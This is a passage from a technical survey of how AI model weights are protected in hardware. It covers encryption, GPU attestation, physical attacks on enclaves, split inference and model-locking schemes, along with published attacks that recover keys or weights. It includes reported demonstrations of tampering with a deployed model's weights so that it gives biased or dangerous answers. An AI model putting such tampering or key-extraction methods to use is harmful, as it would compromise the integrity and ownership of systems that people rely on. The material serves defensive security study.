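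Inside the chip, the weights are unencrypted while the multipliers use them, so probes, power measurements and glitches remain possible. Hua and colleagues exclude power and electromagnetic attacks from MgX's threat model, and argue that recovering weights this way is much harder than recovering a small cryptographic key. But memory encryption puts such a key on the chip. An attacker with an antenna could measure the AES engine rather than target the 25 million weights, and recovering its 128-bit key would let them decrypt everything in DRAM. The engine therefore needs side-channel protection, such as masking. This adds much less overhead than masking the whole accelerator, and designers of cryptographic chips have long experience with it.

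## Enclaves and attested accelerators

Memory encryption protects a model only if the right chip, running the right software, receives the weights. A company that rents a server can't be sure of that, because the cloud provider controls the operating system and its employees can open the machine. An enclave is meant to keep the provider out, and attestation lets the model's owner check that the enclave is genuine before sending it a decryption key.

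### Delivering a model to a rented server

Suppose the camera's maker has a language model that summarises each night's footage but is too large to run on the camera. The maker rents a server with an Nvidia H100 GPU, encrypts the weights, uploads them and keeps the key. Anyone who copies the file from the provider's disks can't read the weights without that key.

The maker then starts a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a customer rents on a shared server, and a confidential one is an enclave that holds a whole operating system. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never receives, so an administrator who dumps the memory sees only ciphertext.

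As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures the software it loads by adding each component to a running record:

new record = H(old record, next component)

H is a hash function. A toy version could multiply the old record by 7, add a number that stands for the component and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, the components 12, 30 and 55 produce the records 12, 14 and 53. If the provider swaps the second component for an altered one numbered 31, the final record is 60 instead of 53. Real hashes have hundreds of bits, so nobody can feasibly design a malicious component that gives the expected record. Measurement lets the maker detect altered software before releasing the key, but doesn't stop that software from running.

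The GPU also blocks firmware that Nvidia has not signed. Because Nvidia publishes few details, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the H100's startup process from open-source drivers, patents and intercepted messages. A small security processor starts first, running firmware that the chip has already authenticated. It checks the signature on the firmware of the GPU's main control processor before starting that processor.

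Next, both chips sign attestation reports. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU at the factory, and the GPU makes a signing key from this secret and measurements of its own firmware. The GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or settings. The model's maker sends a new random number with each request, and the chips include that number in their reports. The provider therefore can't tamper with the machine and then send a report from an earlier, clean start.

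To verify the GPU's report, the maker's software follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It checks with an Nvidia service that none of the certificates has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. These checks expose counterfeit GPUs and altered firmware. But Nvidia makes the chip, signs the firmware and supplies the reference values, so the maker has to trust Nvidia.

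If both reports pass, the maker's key server encrypts the decryption key with a public key that the virtual machine generated, then sends it to the virtual machine. The provider can intercept the message but can't read it. It also can't substitute its own public key, because the processor's report covers the one the virtual machine generated.

The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over PCIe, the connection on which the Hermes attack recorded a whole model. It encrypts each piece of data with session keys agreed with the GPU when the GPU started, then puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU copies the data from the buffer, checks it and decrypts it. A counter advances with every transfer, so replayed data fails the check.

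During inference, prompts and answers cross PCIe in the same way, and a firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected part of its memory. When the model's maker releases the GPU, the GPU erases its keys and memory before the host can read that memory again. The provider can still switch the server off, and customers can copy the model by querying it.

### What Nvidia's GPUs protect

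Nvidia brought confidential computing to GPUs in 2023, with its Hopper generation. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Hopper GPUs as the first to support an enclave. The H100, a Hopper GPU, encrypts the commands and data that cross PCIe but stores the weights unencrypted in its own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the H100 does not protect NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so secure communication between H100s has to go through the host.

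The H100's memory shares a package with its processor, and Nvidia's threat model leaves out attackers who open the package to probe it. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

The GPU's memory depends on the firewall for protection from the host's software. Gu and colleagues tested a related part of the firewall, which hides the GPU's control registers, by trying to read about 4.2 million addresses from the host. Turning on confidential computing cut the share that returned data from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. Nvidia has not documented what most of these do, and the team asked it to explain why they need to stay readable.

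The team also found gaps in the protection of PCIe traffic. The GPU's control processor receives encrypted commands, but the data that manages the command queue is readable. A malicious host can see when the virtual machine issues commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing this data. It can also estimate the size of large transfers from how long they take. None of these gaps exposed any weights, but the team could not assess the path used by Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software, on which most AI programs rely. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

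The next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption to NVLink. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a limit of eight GPUs per protected group. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, would extend the protection to a whole rack.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does, as do Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. But Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, conclude that Blackwell only puts the memory behind a firewall, as Hopper does. They rely on the analysis by Gu and colleagues, who tested an H100, and on their own finding that the GPU's calculations ran at 99.8% of normal speed. A fast enough encryption engine could give the same result, so the speed doesn't rule out encryption. Nvidia's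 page mentions encrypted NVLink but not encrypted memory. Until Nvidia is clearer, a cautious owner should assume that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory.

Yin and Wang also identify a gap in attestation when a customer rents several Blackwell GPUs. The provider runs the program that divides the GPUs among customers and sets the routes between GPUs. The customer can check each GPU and see whether the connections are healthy, but can't verify that program or the routing tables. Encryption should limit what a wrong route reveals, but the customer still has to trust the provider's routing, which someone renting a single GPU doesn't have to do.

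### The cost for language models

Confidential computing barely affects arithmetic inside the GPU. It slows the traffic between processor and GPU, so the cost depends on how often the software makes them communicate:

| Measured by | Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, 229 billion weights on four GPUs, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, the same model on eight GPUs, tuned software | about 3% |
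| Asad and Grunseid | B200, one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Nvidia | B300, 397 billion weights, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, two models that use all their weights for each token, standard software | 13–14% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, two models that use part of their weights for each token, standard software | 25–28% |

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own measurements reach that level in only two of 14 combinations of text length and number of simultaneous requests. The other teams work for confidential-computing companies. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, so small differences between their figures mean little. Both independent teams attribute the large losses to software written for unprotected GPUs.

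Asad and Grunseid measured how long the processor takes to give the GPU a task. Encryption raised the time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test, generating one token for each of eight users took 181 tasks, and confidential computing lengthened this step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the sequence in advance so that the processor could launch it as a single task, the step took 2.50 milliseconds without confidential computing and 2.59 with it, a difference of 4%.

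Yin and Wang found a second cause of the slowdown. A common serving program copies one token's results from the GPU while it prepares the next, which normally saves time. Encrypted transfers must run one at a time, so attempting this overlap only adds delay. Turning off the overlap raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 on an unprotected GPU.

Loading the weights can also be slow. Standard software took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model into a protected B300. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing eight encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. This would help a provider that starts extra servers when demand rises more than one whose servers run all day.

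Faster GPUs can lose a larger share of their performance. The same serving program lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the faster B300, because the calculations took less time on the B300 but the encrypted transfers did not speed up as much.

### Changes after the check

Attestation at start-up can't show what happens to a model later. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published attacks that exploit this gap. It developed them with Nvidia (Eclypsium, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

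After a server loads verified weights, instructions and other settings into memory, any component with enough privileges can change them. Eclypsium calls the resulting mismatch between the files the owner checked and the running model an "integrity gap", as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists firmware, memory controllers and management processors among the possible ways to make such changes, and names the host computer as the easiest target.

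In *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said such attacks take less than a minute and that users notice nothing. Geller adds a subtler possibility from the company's report, that an attacker could bias a coding assistant towards insecure code.

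These are functional attacks like the bit flips described earlier, but an intruder with this much access can choose the new weights freely without having to find weak memory cells. According to 何, Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks them. Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware and hardware, said the problem is not unique to Nvidia.

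Nvidia's reply is convincing if the intruder controls only the host, because a confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firewall are meant to keep the host out. It is less convincing if the intruder breaks into the virtual machine itself, which would leave the start-up measurements correct. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU, so whoever controls it can undermine the GPU's protection too.

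The owner can look for such changes by regularly hashing the weights in GPU memory and comparing the result with the original hash. At the memory speed that Yin and Wang measured on a protected B300, reading 59 GiB takes about 0.02 seconds, though hashing it would take longer. The check must also cover the model's instructions, and an intruder who controls the program that runs the check can falsify the result.

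### Tapping the server's memory

Researchers have also defeated enclaves with cheap hardware. In three attacks published in 2025, they put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory module and its socket:

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | DDR4 | about $50 | Read and changed data in Intel SGX enclaves, and defeated AMD SEV-SNP's attestation |
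| *WireTap* | DDR4 | under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel SGX |
| *TEE.fail* | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including Intel attestation keys, and got round Nvidia's GPU protection |

An attacker has to open the server and usually also needs to control its operating system. A remote hacker can rarely do both, but a dishonest provider can, and one of its technicians may be able to.

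The attacks exploit a trade-off in how servers encrypt memory. Intel's early SGX enclaves used version numbers, but Intel and AMD left them out of their later server enclaves, which protect far more memory. Without them, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can make the processor write known values to an address, record their ciphertexts and recognise those values when they appear there again.

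The *WireTap* team used such a dictionary to find a random number that the processor needs for each signature. Attestation signatures follow the formula

s = (h + d × r) / k, modulo n

where h is the hash of the report, d is the secret attestation key and k is the random number. The signature consists of r and s, and n is public. An attacker who learns k can therefore calculate the key:

d = (s × k − h) / r, modulo n

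Suppose n is 11, h is 4, r is 5 and s is 2, and the attacker has found that k is 3. Then d × 5 must equal 2 × 3 − 4, or 2, modulo 11. So d is 7, because 7 × 5 is 35, which leaves 2 when divided by 11. The calculation is just as easy with real keys, which have 256 bits.

An attacker who has the attestation key can imitate an enclave on an ordinary computer and sign a report that looks genuine. The maker's key server would then send the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. One compromised processor is enough if the key server accepts any genuine chip. The maker can reduce this risk by accepting only particular processors in a guarded data centre.

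*Battering RAM* uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server checks its memory at start-up, then silently redirects some addresses to locations the attacker can use.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of their products, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia pointed to physical security measures in data centres. Yet Gu and colleagues describe a threat model for Nvidia's GPUs in which attackers may have physical access to the host and tap PCIe. Protection of the processor's memory modules against an interposer depends on the provider's locks, cameras and staff, though an owner could easily assume that the GPU's protection covers them too.

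Software attacks have broken enclaves too. Gu and colleagues cite more than ten papers on flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. Manufacturers can often fix these flaws with new firmware, and attestation lets the owner refuse machines without it. But firmware can't add version numbers to memory encryption if the hardware designers left them out.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for releasing keys to attested machines. It is for developers who let customers run valuable models on the customers' own servers. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets them (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

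The exchange follows the steps described above, with a key broker in place of the maker's key server. The broker encrypts the weights' key for the one program that passed its checks. The developer can later withdraw access if the conditions change, but this can't recover weights that a customer has already copied.

OPAQUE said it had run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. The public demonstration instead runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but don't verify GPU signatures. Passing them shows that the code follows the specification, but a developer has to repeat the exchange on the actual servers to learn whether the hardware protects anything.

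The broker also can't distinguish a genuine enclave from an attacker who has extracted its attestation key. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to the research on physical attacks. The weakness matters more for this standard than for an ordinary cloud rental, because the customer who wants the weights may own the server and can secretly fit an interposer.

### Splitting a model on small devices

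A more basic problem on small devices is that the enclave is often too small and slow to run a whole model. Suppose the security camera's enclave has 8 MB of memory and runs on an ordinary processor core. The classifier's 25 MB of weights would not fit, and swapping them in piece by piece would make inference slower still. Designers have therefore tried running part of a model in the enclave and the rest on a faster but untrusted accelerator.

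Tramèr and Boneh (2019) developed such a method in *Slalom*. The accelerator does the matrix multiplications, while the enclave handles steps such as ReLU. To hide the input x, the enclave adds a random mask r before sending it out. Matrix multiplication makes the mask easy to remove:

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

The layer from the checksum example has outputs 5x₁ + 2x₂ and −3x₁ + 4x₂, here with arithmetic modulo 100. If the input is (3, 1) and the mask is (40, 77), the accelerator receives their sum, (43, 78). It returns 371 and 183, which are 71 and 83 modulo 100. The enclave has already calculated the outputs for the mask alone, 54 and 88. It subtracts these to get the correct outputs, 17 and −5. As with a single share in masking, the numbers that the accelerator receives reveal nothing about the input.

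The enclave needs a new mask for each input, and calculating Wr takes as much computation as the layer itself. *Slalom* does this calculation in advance, so it answers requests faster but doesn't reduce the total computation. This suits a device that is idle for much of the day better than a camera that continuously labels ten images a second.

The enclave also has to check that the accelerator multiplied correctly. *Slalom* uses a test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. The enclave picks secret random numbers, here 2 and 7, and uses them to combine the two rows of weights:

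2 × (5, 2) + 7 × (−3, 4) = (−11, 32)

For the input (3, 1), the same combination of the outputs must equal −11 × 3 + 32 × 1, or −1. The correct outputs, 17 and −5, pass because 2 × 17 + 7 × (−5) is −1. Suppose the accelerator returns 20 and −8 instead. These sum to 12, as the correct outputs do, so they would pass the simple checksum described earlier. But they fail this test, because 2 × 20 + 7 × (−8) is −16.

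If the enclave picks each secret number from a million possibilities, a false result passes at most about once in a million attempts. With the combined row calculated in advance, checking a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs takes 512 multiplications, while recomputing the layer takes 65,536. Tramèr and Boneh processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as with everything running in the enclave when the enclave only checked the results, and 4 to 11 times as fast when it also hid the inputs.

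*Slalom* guards against false results and protects the user's privacy, but it does not prevent model theft, because the accelerator needs the weights W in readable form. Other designs try to protect the model by keeping only its most sensitive layers in the enclave. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach and found that the exposed layers let a thief make a much better copy than would be possible by querying a model that ran entirely inside an enclave. As with partial encryption, the thief fills in the missing layers from a public model, then trains the result on a limited number of the victim model's outputs. No single choice of layers to protect worked well for every network and dataset.

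With their remedy, TEESlice, the developer decides what to hide before training. The developer starts with a public model, leaves its weights unchanged, and adds small private components, called slices, which are the only parts trained. The accelerator runs the public model, which the thief already has access to, and the enclave runs the slices. If the camera's maker added one million private 8-bit weights to a public ResNet50, the enclave would need only 1 MB to store them.

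Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice protects a model as well as running all of it in the enclave does, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier ways of splitting a model. But the method requires a suitable public model, so a developer who has spent millions training a model from scratch can't use TEESlice without exposing most of that work.

Some designs for language models instead disguise the exposed weights by shuffling and scaling their columns. *Game of Arrows* (2025) describes an attack that works because scaling does not change a column's direction. For example, scaling the column (5, −3) by 4 gives (20, −12), which points in the same direction. A thief can therefore compare directions to match the columns with those of a public model, as they could if the columns were only shuffled.

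Another shortcut is to reuse masks instead of computing new ones. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes attacks on systems that build every mask from a small stored set. If the set contains ten masks, any eleven masks built from it are linearly dependent, so an attacker who controls the inputs can combine the messages to cancel the masks out. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes. A similar attack made false results pass the integrity checks of other split designs. *Slalom* avoids this weakness by never using a mask twice, so it needs a lot of computation in advance.

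## Tying a model to particular chips

Memory encryption and attested key release are meant to keep the weights away from machines the owner has not approved. Model locking is for cases where a thief gets the file anyway. The developer alters the model so that it works well only with a secret key or on particular chips, which should make a stolen copy of little use elsewhere. If the factory that builds the security camera copies its flash onto a thousand extra boards, a lock tied to each chip would make the extra boards label images badly.

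Unlike a watermark, a lock is supposed to make a copied model useless from the start. The factory can still copy the flash memory. A lock also doesn't help a genuine camera recognise a burglar in an adversarial jacket, because that camera already runs the model with the right key.

### A network trained with a key

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network, or HPNN. The developer chooses some of the network's neurons and gives each a secret key bit k, which is 0 or 1. The neuron then computes

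output = f((−1)^k × sum)

where the sum is the usual weighted sum with its bias, and f is ReLU. A key bit of 0 leaves the sum as it is, and a key bit of 1 reverses its sign.

The developer picks the key first and trains the network with the sign changes in place, so the weights adapt to them. Anyone can then download the weights from a public site, but only licensed chips hold the key needed to reverse the right signs.

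Suppose two neurons have the sums 5x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ − 4x₂, with key bits 0 and 1. The next layer adds their outputs and subtracts 12, and a positive score means "person". For the input (1, 2), the sums are 9 and −5:

| Key | First output | Second output | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (right) | 9 | 5 | 2 | person |
| 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | −3 | empty |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 5 | −7 | empty |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 | empty |

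An ordinary chip reverses no signs, so it behaves as if the key were 0, 0. Chakraborty and colleagues report that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points, depending on the network and the dataset. On a task with ten labels, an 80-point drop from 90% leaves accuracy at 10%, which is no better than random guessing. The lock requires changes to the accelerator's arithmetic units, so owners cannot add it to chips they already have.

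### Solving for the key

Those figures are for a thief who runs the model without the key and doesn't try to find it. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues consider a customer who has the published weights and a licensed chip. The customer can't read the key but can choose the chip's inputs and see its scores.

Because the weights are readable, the attacker can calculate an input at which a chosen neuron's sum is zero. For the second neuron above, (4, 3) is such an input. The attacker then takes small steps that change this sum but not the first one:

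| Input | First sum | Second sum | Score from the licensed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 2.5) | 26 | 2.6 | 14 |
| (4, 3) | 26 | 0 | 14 |
| (3.8, 3.5) | 26 | −2.6 | 16.6 |

The score changes only when the second sum becomes negative. The chip must therefore be reversing that sum, and the key bit is 1. If the bit were 0, the score would change at (4.2, 2.5) instead.

The attack proceeds layer by layer. If a layer has more neurons than an earlier one, it may be impossible to change the input so that only one neuron's sum changes. In that case, the attacker replaces each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1, and trains only these numbers until the model reproduces the chip's outputs for random inputs. The attacker then predicts the inputs at which the next layer's neurons should switch on, and checks whether the chip's output has kinks there. If the kinks are missing, the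 attacker flips the least certain key bits and checks again.

Li and colleagues recovered every key bit in all 12 of their tests, without any training data. The table shows five of these tests. The accuracy with wrong keys is an average over 16 random wrong keys.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
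| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 1,166 | 6 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 112 minutes |

On the two largest networks, a thief would hardly need the attack, because using a wrong key lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. The LeNet results suggest that protecting more neurons would make wrong keys more harmful. It would also slow the attack, but not by enough. For ResNet-18, going from 64 to 196 key bits multiplied the number of queries by only seven, whereas with a good cipher, every added bit doubles the work of trying all the keys.

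Li and colleagues argue that the attack also works on obvious variants, such as multiplying the sum by a secret number or altering single weights. They suggest building the key into the accelerator's arithmetic units instead, so that the key bits interact and each affects more of the output, but left this to future work.

A later design, *LLA* (2025), puts locking units at the output of the accelerator's grid of multipliers. It protects the neurons linked to unusually large values, because a wrong key does the most damage there. The developer can apply it to a finished model by adjusting the weights, and it is designed to use a short key and add negligible overhead. Choosing these neurons addresses the problem that some wrong keys do no harm, but a key bit with a large effect on the output may also be easier to infer from it.

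### Fine-tuning and Deep-Lock

A thief without a licensed chip can fine-tune the locked model instead, by training it further on labelled examples. According to *Deep-Lock*, 10% of the original training data was enough to bring HPNN models to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and to 78.53% on CIFAR-10.

HPNN's designers nevertheless consider it robust against fine-tuning because, as Li and colleagues summarise the argument, fine-tuning from a wrong key takes more computation than training a new network. Training from scratch is the right comparison, but the argument leaves out data, which may be harder for a thief to get than computing time. If a new network trained on the same 10% of the data did noticeably worse than the fine-tuned one, the locked weights would still be worth stealing.

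Deep-Lock encrypts every weight after training:

stored weight = S(w XOR k)

S is an S-box, a fixed table that replaces each value with another. The designers used the S-box from AES. They also used the AES key schedule, which expands one master key into many smaller ones, to give each weight its own k.

Suppose a 4-bit weight is 5 (0101) and its key is 0110. XORing them gives 0011, which the table might replace with 1011 (−5). To unlock the weight, the device looks up 1011 in the reverse table, gets 0011 and applies the key again to recover 0101. With the wrong key 1110, it would get 1101 (−3).

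The right key restores the weights, so the network loses no accuracy. With 100 random wrong keys, three small networks did no better on average than guessing. The device unlocks the weights for every query so that no readable model stays in memory. Unlocking in software added little time for networks with 86,166 and 180,438 weights, but noticeably more for one with 1.25 million. The camera's network is 20 times as large, so the camera would probably need a dedicated circuit for it.

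In Deep-Lock's own tests, fine-tuning the locked networks with 10% of the training data left accuracy at the level of guessing. This is good evidence that the locked weights are useless as a starting point. A thief might still be able to build a working model by discarding the stolen weights and training a new network on the same data.

A thief could also use a public model to find the keys if the protected model shares weights with it. Anyone who knows a weight's original value can undo the S-box and the XOR to find its key. In the AES schedule for a 128-bit key, 16 consecutive bytes are enough to calculate all the others. If a maker continued that schedule across the whole model, four neighbouring 32-bit weights shared with the public model could be enough to decrypt the rest.

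### Keys from a chip's physical variations

Both designs need somewhere safe to store the key. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) recommends physical unclonable functions, or PUFs, which remove the need to store it. A PUF is a circuit whose response depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. For example, each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Most cells settle the same way every time, but the pattern differs from chip to chip. Rowhammer can serve the same purpose, because the cells it flips differ between memory chips.

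The responses are slightly noisy. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, estimate an error rate of 5% for SRAM, while a decryption key has to be exactly right. The chip can correct errors with the help of some stored data that need not be secret. Suppose five cells start as 10110 and the maker wants them to represent a key bit of 1, written 11111. The maker stores the difference:

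10110 XOR 11111 = 01001

If the fourth cell later starts differently, the chip reads 10100. Combining this with the stored value gives 11101, and the majority is still 1. A chip whose cells start as 01011 would get 00010 and decode the bit as 0.

If each cell is wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote of five cells is wrong about one time in 860. A 256-bit key would then contain an error on about a quarter of start-ups, so real devices need stronger error-correcting codes.

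In *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) XOR some of a model's weights with PUF responses. They leave the other weights readable to save time, so, as with selective encryption, a thief may be able to reconstruct the protected ones. In their example, accuracy falls from 97% on the right machine to 75% on a clone. They prefer an inaccurate copy to one that fails completely, because the thief may not notice the protection. But a copy with 75% accuracy may be good enough for some thieves, and it is a useful starting point for fine-tuning.

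Dorfmeister and colleagues simulated the PUF in software and considered only a thief who has the file but not the running machine. Someone who can inspect the machine's memory after decryption can copy the original weights. A repair can also lock out the rightful owner, because if the component that provides the PUF fails, the maker has to encrypt the original model again for the new component.

### Finding a key one bit at a time

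Even a key from a good PUF offers little protection if an attacker can tell which guesses are nearly right. In a scheme by Rajendran and colleagues, the key determines which neighbouring columns of weights to swap in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each of the network's three hidden layers has 512 columns, or 256 pairs, so trying every combination of three independent keys, one per layer, would take 2⁷⁶⁸ attempts. Without the key, accuracy falls from 96.04% to 52.96%.

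*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that took about seven minutes. It assumes that the attacker has read the locked weights out of the chip and has 5,000 labelled images, but has no access to the PUF. The attacker starts with a key of all zeros, tries both values of each bit in turn, and keeps whichever gives the higher accuracy. One pass through 256 bits takes only 512 tests.

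The attack recovered 217 of the 256 key bits on average and raised accuracy to 93.47%, about three percentage points below the 96.45% of the team's original model. Testing eight bits at a time raised accuracy to 93.92% but took an hour. The team used the same key in all three layers, which made the search easier. Independent keys would take longer to find, but the attacker would not have to try every possible combination if accuracy still rose with each correct bit.

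Basak and colleagues report that a new network trained on the same 5,000 images reached only 59% accuracy. This is surprisingly low, since ordinary networks usually exceed 90% when trained on that many handwritten digits, so a thief might not need the locked model for such an easy task.

### Locks based on timing and number formats

Clifford and colleagues also designed locks for hardware without special security features. In one, the developer encrypts the weights with a key made from the number of clock cycles that a GPU takes to do a series of additions. An RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000, which contain the same type of chip, both took 309,338 cycles, and an A100 took 307,289. An image classifier locked this way kept its accuracy of 95.4% when decrypted correctly. Otherwise, its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Decryption took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time when the model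 loaded and did not slow inference.

The cycle count has at most 20 bits, which allows about a million keys. At 0.3 seconds per attempt, one processor core could try them all in under four days. Clifford and colleagues slow each attempt by changing the distribution of the weights before encryption. A wrong key then produces plausible weights, so the attacker has to run the model on test data to rule out the key. This extends the search to about 16 days, and much longer for a larger model. But GPUs of the same type usually give the same count, so an attacker can try the counts of common GPUs first, and the paper lists several of these counts.

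Another of their locks uses the rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic. These errors also depend on the version of the machine-learning software, so an ordinary update could lock out a paying customer.

Clifford and colleagues call these methods hard locks. Their soft locks let the model run anywhere but make it inaccurate in certain number formats. The developer fine-tunes it to minimise

loss in the licensed format + λ × (ε − loss in the unlicensed format)²

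The first term keeps the model accurate in the licensed format, and the second pushes the other loss towards a high target, ε. The results for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 depend on the pair of formats:

| Licensed format | Unlicensed format | Licensed accuracy | Unlicensed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 8-bit floating point | 92% | 25% |
| 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 91% | 30% |
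| 16-bit floating point, variant | 8-bit integer | 91% | 10% |
| 8-bit integer | 8-bit floating point | 50% | 43% |

The last lock failed, and it reduced accuracy on licensed chips from 89% to 50%. The others work without slowing inference, but a thief whose chip supports the licensed format can run the model normally. On other chips, the thief can emulate the format in software. In a test with a language model of 2.7 billion weights, emulating 8-bit integers reduced speed from 3,505 to 1,865 tokens a second. The lock would then roughly double the thief's computing costs, but the model would still be usable.

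A similar lock makes a model fail when someone sets a share of its weights to zero to save computation. Retraining restored most of the accuracy within about five passes through the data when half the weights were set to zero, but not when 5% or 25% were. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights weakened the lock without any retraining.

### Deliberately aged chips

*Older and Wiser* proposes a wear-based lock for accelerators that do arithmetic inside their SRAM. Each cell adds or subtracts a small voltage, and a converter reads the total. The maker ages randomly chosen cells by running them at a high voltage, which can take about two weeks. An aged cell might then contribute only 24% of its normal voltage. For example, four cells that contribute 1, 1, −1 and 1 on a fresh chip add up to 2. If the first two have aged, the total is 0.24 + 0.24 − 1 + 1, or 0.48.

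The developer then fine-tunes the model to minimise

loss on the aged chip − λ × loss on a fresh chip

In simulations with several image classifiers, accuracy stayed close to the original on aged chips but fell to about 10% on fresh ones. The lock adds no circuits and does not slow inference. Ten years of normal use would reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point. The main drawback is that a maker who ages every chip differently also has to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each chip before selling it.

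The paper's security argument is that a chip with a megabit of SRAM has 2^1,048,576 possible ageing patterns, too many to try. It assumes that the thief has no training data and cannot detect the ageing from outside the chip. A thief with data could fine-tune the stolen weights for a fresh chip, which the paper does not test. The second assumption is doubtful too, since the lock works only because aged and fresh chips give different results. Someone who can load their own weights onto a licensed chip might find the aged cells by comparing the chip's sums with the correct ones.

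### How locks compare with standard encryption

The number of possible keys matters only if an attacker has no better method than trying them all. AES has withstood public attempts to find such a method for about 25 years. If a single bit of an AES key is wrong, the decrypted weights are as useless as with a random key, so the attacker can't tell that the guess was close. With locks that swap columns or reverse signs, a nearly correct key gives a nearly correct model because neural networks tolerate small errors, so the attacker can improve the guess step by step.

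Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locks provides security by itself, and recommend using them in addition to encryption. Their strongest version derives an ordinary 256-bit AES key from an SRAM PUF. Its security comes from AES and the PUF, and the model needs no special treatment.

With HPNN, one public file works on every licensed chip, but all those chips must share a key, so one customer who works out the key can unlock the model for everyone. Encryption can also work with a single file if the developer encrypts the short decryption key separately for each chip. A customer can still share the decryption key, but must break into a chip to get it, whereas queries are enough to find an HPNN key.

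If the chip applies an HPNN key during the calculation, a thief who reads the decrypted weights from memory still gets a locked model. Encrypting the accelerator's memory also protects against this theft, and that protection doesn't depend on how much a wrong key lowers the model's accuracy.

### A wrong key as a backdoor

Locking can also give an attacker a new way to make a model misbehave. Some designers lock the accelerator's circuits instead of the model, so that the factory can't sell working chips of its own. Many of these locks are designed so that each wrong key corrupts the circuit's output for only a tiny fraction of inputs. This makes the right key harder to find with automated solvers, but it also means that a chip with a wrong key can work almost normally.

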